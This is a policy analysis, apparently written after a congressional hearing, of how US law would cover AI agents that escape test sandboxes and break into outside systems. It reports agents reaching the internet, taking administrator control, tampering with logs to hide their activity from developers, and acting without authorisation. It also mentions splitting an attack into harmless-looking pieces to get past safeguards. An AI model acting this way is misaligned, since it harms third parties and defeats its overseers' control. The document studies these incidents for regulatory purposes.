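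This would fill the gap in the example, because prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anybody intended the access. It may also go further than Hawley's public description. Roll Call reports that he wanted to punish "reckless" design. A reckless developer knows about a serious risk and takes it anyway, but a developer that should have known may only have been careless. Murphy has said executives could go to prison, so Congress would need to choose carefully between those standards.

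Frontier developers could hardly dispute knowledge, because they test their models for hacking ability and publish the results. Almost every case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is Chilson's standard of reasonable care but with possible prison sentences.

One advantage of the "should have known" wording is that ignorance would be a poor defence. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could reduce its legal risk by not testing its models for hacking. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to document the risks, containment measures and approvals whenever they reduce a model's guardrails. More developers would presumably follow that advice if their executives faced prosecution.

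Bailey is sceptical of amending the CFAA for AI because such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral". Congress could answer at least part of this objection by making it an offence to recklessly let any program under one's control break into a computer. This wording would cover AI agents, computer worms and future kinds of programs.

Ohm suggested that Congress go further for the worst harms and consider strict liability when an AI agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. The Hugging Face incident would not qualify on the known facts. The rule would matter more if an agent shut down a hospital, because proving which engineer had been careless could take years.

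### Chilson's concession

Chilson is open to a new duty to reduce grave risks only if current law "gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harms".

There are good reasons to think it does. A company can lose only what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less once the possible damage exceeds its assets and insurance. A developer may also expect that victims will never trace a break-in to its model. And compensation is a poor substitute for prevention if an agent disables a city's water supply.

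Chilson's proposed duty would probably not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which was serious but not catastrophic. He would leave those cases to the FTC and the courts. Plummer's proposals and the SAFE AI Act would impose more specific obligations on developers before anything goes wrong.

In White's account, regulators decide whether the law is too weak and the FTC looks to establish the duty. That would be difficult because the FTC's procedure for making rules about unfair practices is slow, and developers could challenge a broad new duty in court, arguing that only Congress may create it. A statute would be legally safer, but Congress would have to pass it.

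The concession also needs a deadline. If the FTC's investigation ends without a case, Chilson could conclude that the developers did nothing unlawful, while Plummer could conclude that the law is inadequate. Congress could reduce that ambiguity and get Burlison a proper answer to his question by asking the FTC to report by a fixed date on which break-ins Section 5 covers, what the agency could make the developers do, and which cases it could not bring.

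## Disclosure: who must report a cyber incident, to whom and how soon

The FTC and the courts can act only on break-ins they hear about, and no general federal rule yet requires private companies to report them. Reporting incidents to CISA is currently mandatory for federal civilian agencies and voluntary for everyone else, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

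This was the point of Leiserson's remark about the soda straw. Suppose one intruder gets into a bank, a hospital and a software company in the same week. The bank tells its banking regulator, the hospital tells the health department if it has lost patient records, and the software company may tell nobody. No agency can then see that the same intruder was behind all three break-ins.

In 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline interrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast. CISA heard about it from the FBI rather than from the company. Congress passed CIRCIA the next year. Andrew Garbarino of New York later said at a House Homeland Security Committee hearing that Congress had acted after waking up to "gaps in cyber incident reporting".

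### What CIRCIA requires

The act sets the deadlines and leaves most of the detail to a regulation, which CISA proposed in April 2024. The proposal would cover an organisation in any of 16 critical infrastructure sectors if it is too large to count as a small business or meets a separate test for its sector. The sector tests would cover some small operators, such as water systems serving more than 3,300 people and the rural hospitals that Medicare classes as "critical access". PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026) gives an estimated total of 316,244 organisations.

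They would have to report only "substantial" incidents. Under the proposal, an incident is substantial if it causes any of these:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems;
- a serious effect on the safety or resilience of its operations;
- a disruption of its business or services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or private data through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud company.

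The last item sets no minimum level of harm, so a minor intrusion could count if it came through a supplier.

An organisation has 72 hours to report a covered incident, starting when it reasonably believes that one has occurred. If it pays a ransom, it must report the payment within 24 hours. These deadlines are too long for reports to help the victim during a fast attack. The ransom attack that Unit 42 described, for example, took less than ten hours. The reports are mainly useful for warning the next victim and for connecting incidents that look unrelated.

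Congress tried to remove companies' fear that a report would be used against them. Government bodies generally may not use a CIRCIA report to take enforcement action against the company that sent it. Private opponents cannot use the report as evidence in court, and journalists cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request. These protections do not cover the underlying facts, so a customer can still sue over the break-in, and the FTC can still investigate the company using other evidence. The ban on enforcement does not obviously protect an AI developer whose model caused an incident that another company reported.

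A company that does not report faces no automatic fine. CISA can ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, and then refer the matter to the attorney general, who can take the company to court. Information that a company hands over only under subpoena loses the special protections, so its lawyers have good reason to recommend reporting on time.

### Why the regulation is late

None of this applies yet, because CISA has not issued the final regulation. The delay has several causes:

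- **March 2022:** CIRCIA became law. It gave CISA two years to propose a regulation and 18 months after that to finish it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).
- **August 2025:** With the October deadline approaching, CISA moved its target to May 2026. Officials later indicated that they would change the process because of an industry backlash, according to The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*.
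- **March 2026:** CISA had planned a series of town hall meetings to hear more from industry. It called them off when funding for its parent department lapsed, and warned that the lapse would probably delay the regulation, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) records.
- **June 2026:** The meetings took place. The following month CISA was aiming for September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).
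- **1 October 2026:** CISA sent the final version to the White House for review. It was still there on 10 November.

Leiserson was still asking for the law's implementation on 2 December. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) notes that the White House has often cleared such regulations within a few weeks, so two months is fairly slow, though the review can normally take up to 90 days. A major regulation usually takes effect at least 60 days after publication. Companies are therefore unlikely to have any duty under CIRCIA before February 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the law.

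The text under review is not public, so it is unclear how far CISA has met the objections to its first version. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (Mondaq, 2026), which Wiley also issued as an alert, lists the main objections. Companies said the proposal covered too many of them, would flood CISA with reports of trivial incidents, demanded sensitive information from victims, and was not aligned closely enough with other reporting rules.

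The complaint that CISA would be flooded with reports has some merit. If one covered organisation in twenty had a reportable incident each year, CISA would receive about 15,800 reports, or 43 a day, and it has lost many of its staff. But software can sort 43 reports a day without much trouble, and a report that looks trivial may link two others. Raising the threshold would work against Leiserson's aim of a wider view of incidents.

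The complaint about duplication is stronger. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) points out that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements run by 22 agencies. A rural hospital with one technician should not have to spend the first day of an attack reporting it on several different forms.

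CIRCIA already partly addresses overlapping reporting requirements. A company need not report to CISA if it sends substantially similar information to another agency on a similar timetable and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. This exception has little effect until the agencies sign those agreements. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rules into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

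In the meantime, CISA has improved its form for voluntary reports. Since 9 November the form has included questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and has used MITRE ATT&CK terms to describe intruders' activity. CISA hopes this will help it connect related incidents. But none of the categories Mascellino lists is for AI agents. If the final CIRCIA form follows the same pattern, CISA could receive thousands of reports and still not know how many incidents involved AI.

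### Voluntary sharing under the 2015 act

Sharing information under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is voluntary. The law protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with one another, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

A CIRCIA report describes what happened to a particular victim, while companies sharing information under the 2015 act mostly exchange technical details that help others recognise or block an attack. These include the address of a server an intruder used or the flaw that let the intruder in. A company can share such details without admitting that anyone broke into its own systems, but it must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

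The act probably covers the traces of a stray AI agent too, because its definition of a threat indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, whatever the motive. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share this kind of information, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to update them, for example by adding distillation attacks, which use a model's answers to train a copy of it.

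The act is also due to expire on 11 December 2026, nine days after the hearing, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It first lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods.

A long renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it. He wants the bill to limit government pressure on social media companies. He objects to the past conduct of the agency CISA, which is separate from the act with the same initials. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the act for ten years and that the Senate version would not. The Trump administration's cyber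 officials have asked for a straightforward extension.

Thirty-five business groups argued in a letter to the leaders of the two armed services committees that AI has made renewal more urgent, because defenders must now share information faster. Daniel's experience suggests that another short lapse would do limited damage. He had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Starks notes that a change of committee leaders could make a long renewal in 2027 more or less likely.

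### What California and New York require of AI developers

CIRCIA requires the victim to report, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the company that built the model to report. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York has already opened registration for the developers it covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

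Both laws require reports of a "critical safety incident". California's definition has four parts, and New York's amended act follows it closely:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
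- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The last part does not apply to tests designed to produce that kind of deception. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

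| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

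The penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Executives would probably worry more about the embarrassment of breaking the law.

New York's shorter deadline will matter less than it seems to, because the two states have almost the same reporting criteria. Most of those criteria concern deaths, injuries and very large losses, and none of the known harm from the 2026 break-ins was of that kind.

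### One break-in under all the rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a model under test at a large AI developer in California escapes its sandbox. It enters the systems of an American software company with 400 employees and copies source code and 20,000 customer records, including passwords. The software company notices on 4 March. The developer learns of the break-in from its own records on 10 March. Suppose also that CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA is in force unchanged.

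| Rule | Who must report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | The software company, if it is large enough or meets the sector test | CISA | 7 March |
| 2015 act | Nobody; either company may share technical details | CISA or other companies | No deadline |
| SB 53 | The developer, if the incident meets the definition | California's Office of Emergency Services | 25 March |
| RAISE Act | The developer, if the incident meets the definition | New York's Department of Financial Services | 13 March |
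| State laws on data breaches | The software company | The affected customers and often state officials | 3 April for Californians |

The last row comes from every state's older laws on telling people that someone has taken their personal data. If the software company is publicly traded, rules the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 may also require it to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the incident is material.

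Nearly all the definite duties in the table fall on the software company. The developer knows which model did it, how it got out and whether it went anywhere else, but may have no duty to tell any government body. Nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, so only the deception part of the definition could apply.

That part could matter if the model had altered logs to hide its activity from the developer's staff. This is plausible, because METR's president told the Senate that OpenAI's agents had interfered with logs. The developer would have a weak defence if it said this happened during a test, because a test of hacking ability is not designed to make a model deceive the people running it. It could argue more convincingly that the episode did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk. That phrase leaves a lot of room for judgement, and the developer is the first to judge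 whether it applies.

CIRCIA might also require the developer to report an incident on its own systems. Most large AI developers are probably covered organisations, and an agent that takes administrator control of its developer's machines has arguably caused an incident there too. The developer would have to report it only if the effect on its systems was substantial. CISA could settle whether such a takeover counts as an incident by stating in its guidance if a company's own AI agent can act "without lawful authority" on that company's systems.

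The most serious gap is that none of these rules requires the developer to tell the software company. CIRCIA's 72 hours begin only when the victim believes an incident has happened, so a victim that notices nothing never has to report. Hugging Face is the only victim of the 2026 break-ins known to have detected the intrusion itself. The others would not have had to report under CIRCIA until the developer contacted them. If developers had been required to warn victims within a few days, the Australian government would have heard about the Medicare breach sooner. Such a duty would place very little burden on developers.

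Several other events would escape all the rules in the table:

- The model reaches the internet but does not enter anybody's systems. OpenAI's staff saw agents get online in May, and an early report of that could have been more useful than any report after July.
- The victim is a small company that no sector test covers, and the model copies nothing personal.
- The victim is a foreign organisation with no American customers, in which case only the law of its own country may help.
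- Neither company notices.

Members of Congress have proposed federal reporting duties for AI developers. Such duties could cover some of these cases, but only if the threshold for reporting were lower than in the two state laws.

### An outage with no attacker

Suppose a bank installs a faulty security patch and its payment system fails for a day. CIRCIA does not apply, because it defines an incident as something that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", and the bank is authorized to patch its own computers. The state AI laws do not apply either, even if an AI model found the flaw that the bank was patching. Under the 2015 act, the bank could tell other companies about that flaw. The act less clearly covers a warning that the patch itself causes crashes, though the bank has little need for special legal protection to give one.

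The bank does have to tell its federal regulator within 36 hours of deciding that the failure is serious enough to report, under a rule that banking agencies adopted in 2021. The agencies gave a failed system upgrade as one example. Telephone companies similarly report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission, whatever the cause. Both requirements depend on the harm, whether or not anyone finds an intruder, so Congress could use them as a model if it wanted to learn about failures like those of November.

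Microsoft had no comparable general duty to report when Outlook went down. A bank reports to its banking regulator, so an airline about to install the same patch might not hear about the problem.

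## Morgan Plummer's testimony: binding rules for AI developers

No federal rule yet requires AI developers to report when their models break into someone else's computers. Morgan Plummer asked Congress to create one as part of a wider set of duties. According to Johnson, he told the members that Congress "must place mandatory guardrails on frontier AI companies themselves" instead of relying on the industry to regulate itself.

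His organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had already made this case to the Senate. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute told Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short unless Congress added binding standards and independent audits.

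### Tests before release

Plummer wanted developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous cyber capabilities before releasing them. The big developers already do a lot of this testing, but a legal duty would stop them from skipping a test when a competitor is about to launch.

A serious test measures how much hacking a model can do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym. It also checks whether testers can get round the safeguards, for instance by splitting an attack into harmless-looking pieces, as the Chinese spies did with Claude. If the model failed the test, the developer would have to improve the safeguards, restrict who could use the model, or withhold it from release.

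This could prevent some AI-assisted attacks, because criminals would find it harder to rent a capable model that would help them. It would do less to stop criminals who download an open-weight model from abroad, or who get good results from a weaker model with a well-built harness.

The Hugging Face break-in and the break-ins involving Irregular happened during the kind of test that Plummer wants Congress to require. A law that required more agentic hacking tests without requiring containment could lead to more escapes. Anthropic's current rules for its outside testers, such as cutting off the internet by default and checking the sandbox before starting, would be a decent first draft of a legal minimum.

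The Australian break-ins expose another gap, because a capability test might show that a model can get into a government portal but not that it will try to while looking up medicine spending. Developers would also have to watch how their agents behave on ordinary tasks.

Checking the results takes staff. In June, Nick Leiserson's institute, the Institute for Security and Technology, examined a proposed framework centered on a mandatory test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models. CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have released its model if CAISI had not finished the test by a deadline. The institute's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that such a requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up.

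### Reports and evaluators

Plummer also wanted developers to report serious incidents to any relevant federal regulator. Reporting one incident may help prevent the next. For example, a regulator who heard in May that OpenAI's agents were getting online could have asked why the tests were continuing.

That depends on what counts as serious. A threshold based on harm, like most of those in the California and New York laws, would not have covered that warning. Anthropic, Google and Meta also could not have reported break-ins they had not yet noticed.

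Independent evaluators could help with detection. Plummer told the members that evaluators need enough access "to verify that safeguards are working" and to monitor how fast AI development is moving inside the companies. In practice, that means being able to examine unreleased models and test records, and to talk to the people who ran the tests. An independent evaluator might have found the January break-in that Anthropic's first search missed. Monitoring the pace of development is less directly connected to cyber incidents, but it could give some warning that models are about to become too capable for their sandboxes to contain.

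White reports that Plummer also wanted more protection for evaluators. An outsider who probes a company's safeguards may be breaking its terms of service, and could lose access or be threatened with legal action. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points to the related weakness that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. An evaluator who depends on a developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. In an earlier proposal, the Federation asked Congress for a safe harbour that would legally protect people who study generative AI platforms.

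However, independent evaluators can also fail to contain the models they test. An open connection at Irregular, an outside tester, let models from three developers onto the internet. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with no contract to protect, yet Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's test. Any law that gives evaluators more access should hold them to the same containment rules as developers.

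There may also be too few evaluators. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls. If these governments all pass such laws at about the same time, they will compete for the same small group of specialists.

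### Security tools for government agencies

Finally, Plummer asked for government agencies to get wider access to AI security tools. Agencies would need money to buy the tools, staff who can run them, and permission to use models without some of the usual filters. Without that permission, an analyst at CISA could run into the same refusals as Hugging Face's investigators. Developers could solve this by verifying agencies and giving them a version of the model that does not refuse.

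This request would help with both AI-assisted attacks and agentic hacks, since an agency has to find an intruder before it knows whether a person sent it. It could also make outages more common for a while. Agencies with better tools will find more flaws in their own systems, and patching in a hurry can cause outages, as the NSA's network failure in November showed. The same budget should probably cover patch testing.

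None of Plummer's other requests would have affected the November outages, because they all address models that misbehave or that people misuse.

### The SAFE AI Act

The bill closest to Plummer's testimony is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors are Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft in the week of the hearing. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill.

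The draft is aimed at developers of frontier models, not at every business that uses AI. Its main provisions, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Johnson and the sponsors describe them, are these:

- **Duties.** Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and follow them, report incidents, and disclose how far they let AI carry out research and development by itself.
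- **Evaluators.** Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies deployed them, whether to the public or only to their own staff.
- **Standards.** Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the commerce secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous.
- **Pace.** CAISI could require a developer to keep within limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and to maintain meaningful human oversight.
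- **Liability.** Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
- **Penalties.** Violations would bring civil penalties, and the government could issue emergency orders to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.
- **Start dates.** The emergency power would apply almost immediately, but most of the rest would wait 18 months.

The liability provision would matter most to a victim like Hugging Face because, unlike the CFAA, it is written to cover unintended actions. It would also make it harder for a developer to refer the victim to a contractor such as Irregular. The developer would be liable to the victim and could then try to recover the money from the contractor.

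The provision fits AI-assisted attacks less well. When a model breaks into a system on a criminal's instructions, the criminal intended the attack, but the developer may not have. Congress should say whether such an attack counts, because the answer could greatly change how much developers have to pay. A developer can limit how often its own tests go wrong much more easily than it can limit what millions of customers ask for.

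Government evaluators inside OpenAI could have made a difference in early July, though they probably would not have found the zero-day that first let the agents out. They might have heard that agents had taken administrator control of the supporting software on 5 July, and they could have objected when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days later. If OpenAI had gone ahead anyway, the government would have needed a power such as an emergency order to stop it.

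Much would depend on how the final text defines "internal deployment". OpenAI's prototype was a research model under test, and a company could argue that testing comes before deployment. Unless the text covers testing explicitly, the evaluators could come in too late, after the company has already tested the model.

### How the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts differ

Two other bills compete with the SAFE AI Act. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that she published in June with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced a narrower version in July, and Trahan has since revised it without him. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

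| | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and a House Republican | A House Democrat | A Senate Democrat |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Control over release | The government sets safety standards and can block a model | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |

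Licensing the release of models, as the MONITOR Act would, is poorly suited to dealing with a model that escapes before release, though the Act looks the strictest. OpenAI never released the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Licensing would do more against AI-assisted attacks, which usually involve publicly available models.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness for a different reason. It focuses on catastrophic risk, and the July text, which the U.S. House of Representatives published as *The FRONTIER Act*, defines that risk with much the same thresholds as California's law. The known break-ins of 2026 fell far below them. Developers would report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, according to Trahan's summary in Capitol Releases, so what they report would depend on how the law defines such an incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*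 found that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm for an incident to count, which would help with early warnings. But the draft also left out models that deceive their developers to get around controls, so an agent that altered logs might have gone unreported.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), ARI objected that the July version would still let developers decide whether to release dangerous models. It also objected that state laws would lose their force at once, while the private market for checking AI companies would take years to build. Trahan's revision addresses much of this criticism, since the government could block a model and state laws would survive, but the market still has to be built.

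The Institute for Security and Technology, which employs Leiserson, suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers. That favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, at least while the number of developers stays so small.

### The Democrats' case

Maxwell Frost's demand that developers secure the systems they operate is the simplest argument for binding rules. In his view, the stronger a model is, the greater the duty of whoever runs it to secure it.

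The evidence mostly supports him. An open internet connection is plainly a gap, and OpenAI resumed its tests after it knew that agents could get out. The zero-day is a harder case, because no operator can fix a vulnerability it does not know about. But an operator can assume that such vulnerabilities exist and add a second safeguard behind the first. Within about six weeks of stopping its tests, Anthropic added a monitor that can end a task and alert a person, so such a safeguard was within the industry's ability.

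In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that the industry polices itself even as its models escape from tests and attack outsiders. Maloy was milder. She wants companies to show that they have done the necessary work before their systems go into wide use, with "an outside set of eyes" to check it. Her version probably has a better chance of attracting more Republicans.

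Some of the technology industry also wants rules. Two days after the midterm elections, Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). Companies may hope that federal standards would spare them a different law in every state, though none of these three bills would guarantee that.

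Rather than wait for a law, the Democrats promised to launch investigations from January into the security practices of companies that test models with advanced hacking abilities. Documents would be the most useful thing they could get. OpenAI's internal messages between late May and 7 July would show who knew about the escapes and why the tests went on. The contracts with Irregular would show who was supposed to check the internet connection. Google could explain what happened between late July, when it learned of its break-ins, and September, when it confirmed them. Meta has explained very little, so almost any answer from it would be useful.

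These records would also help Congress choose between the bills. Congress needs penalties if the companies already had good containment rules and ignored them, and standards if they had no such rules. Scolding chief executives at a televised hearing would not show which was the case.

### What the companies have promised

Nancy Mace suggested that private organisations might have to take the lead, and the administration has largely let them. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). White adds that the commitments include independent evaluations. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) lists Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the executives at the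 White House meeting.

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A reasonable argument for Mace's position is that developers know their models best and can act quickly. Anthropic halted its hacking tests at once and had new rules for its testers within weeks. No agency would have written a regulation in that time. But Anthropic acted after its models had broken into several organisations. OpenAI's staff also knew their models best, yet they looked into a security alert in June and let the test continue.

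The administration's approach is also less voluntary than it sounds. A June executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. They also report that the White House's "SI Force" (short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI) has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company that wants government contracts and friendly treatment may feel unable to refuse.

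Informal pressure can work well, but only while the White House cares, and the next president could drop it immediately. It is also hard on the companies, which have no written standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal.

It is too early to say whether the companies have kept the September commitments, because the deadline for hiring auditors fell after the hearing. In July 2023, leading AI companies had made earlier promises to the White House to test their models for cybersecurity and other risks before release, protect the models' weights, and encourage outsiders to report problems. Two years later, researchers led by Jennifer Wang graded 16 companies on how far their public conduct matched such promises. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%.

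Those grades measure what companies had disclosed, so a firm that had excellent security but kept the details secret would have scored badly. Still, outsiders could not have told such a firm from one that had done nothing, which is a fair criticism of voluntary promises.

The break-ins also show that a company can keep a promise and still hurt somebody by the way it keeps it. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for dangerous hacking abilities, as they had promised, when their models got out. The September accord could have the same problem if an auditor confirms that a company has internal controls but doesn't try to break out of its sandbox. A company that has to choose its own auditor by December 31 may also not choose the most demanding one.

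### Would a rule be out of date on arrival?

Much in the record supports Eric Burlison's objection that a rule taking two or three years would arrive too late. CIRCIA, for example, still has no final regulation. Even if Congress moved quickly and passed the SAFE AI Act by the end of June 2027, most of its provisions would not take effect until the end of 2028, just over two years after the hearing. Hashim and colleagues support the bill but call the 18-month wait its biggest problem.

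Congress can move faster at the drafting stage. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* praised the seven-week turnaround from Trahan and Obernolte's June draft to the bill they introduced in July. The bill then went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still lists it as pending.

But a late rule is still useful if it doesn't depend on details that change. Duties to keep a model under test away from other people's computers and to tell the victim will make sense for as long as anyone tests models. A rule requiring developers to block a particular piece of software from reaching the internet would be obsolete within months.

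The broad duties Plummer relies on can probably cope with new technology, and the best evidence comes from Burlison's own side of the argument. Neil Chilson's preferred law, Section 5, has banned unfair and deceptive practices since 1938, before computer hacking existed. It has lasted because it describes a kind of conduct and leaves the details to the FTC and the courts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators negotiating a separate bill in September also wanted to place a general duty of care on AI companies.

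Nobody knows exactly what a general duty requires until a regulator or a court decides. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think the bill can avoid this uncertainty. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, likes the bill because it sets one public standard (adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk) and lets licensed verifiers improve their methods as the science changes. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice.

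That arrangement would keep the tests current, but competition among verifiers could push standards down. A developer that can choose its verifier may prefer a less strict one, and the government would find out only after something had gone wrong. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government sets the standards, which removes that incentive but brings back the risk of delay, because officials must write the standards and keep updating them.

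The definition of who is covered can also go out of date. California's law identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A definition based on what a model can do in a hacking test would last longer, but a developer would have to run the test to learn whether the law applied to it.

Congress could meet most of Burlison's objection by splitting the law into two parts. The technical standards need an agency, consultation and regular revision, and may well take 18 months. Congress could impose a few other duties without those steps, requiring developers from the day the law takes effect to seal the sandbox before a hacking test, stop the test if a model gets out, and tell the victim and a named federal office within three days of finding a break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised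 or adopted several of these measures, so they would have little basis for claiming they need 18 months to prepare.
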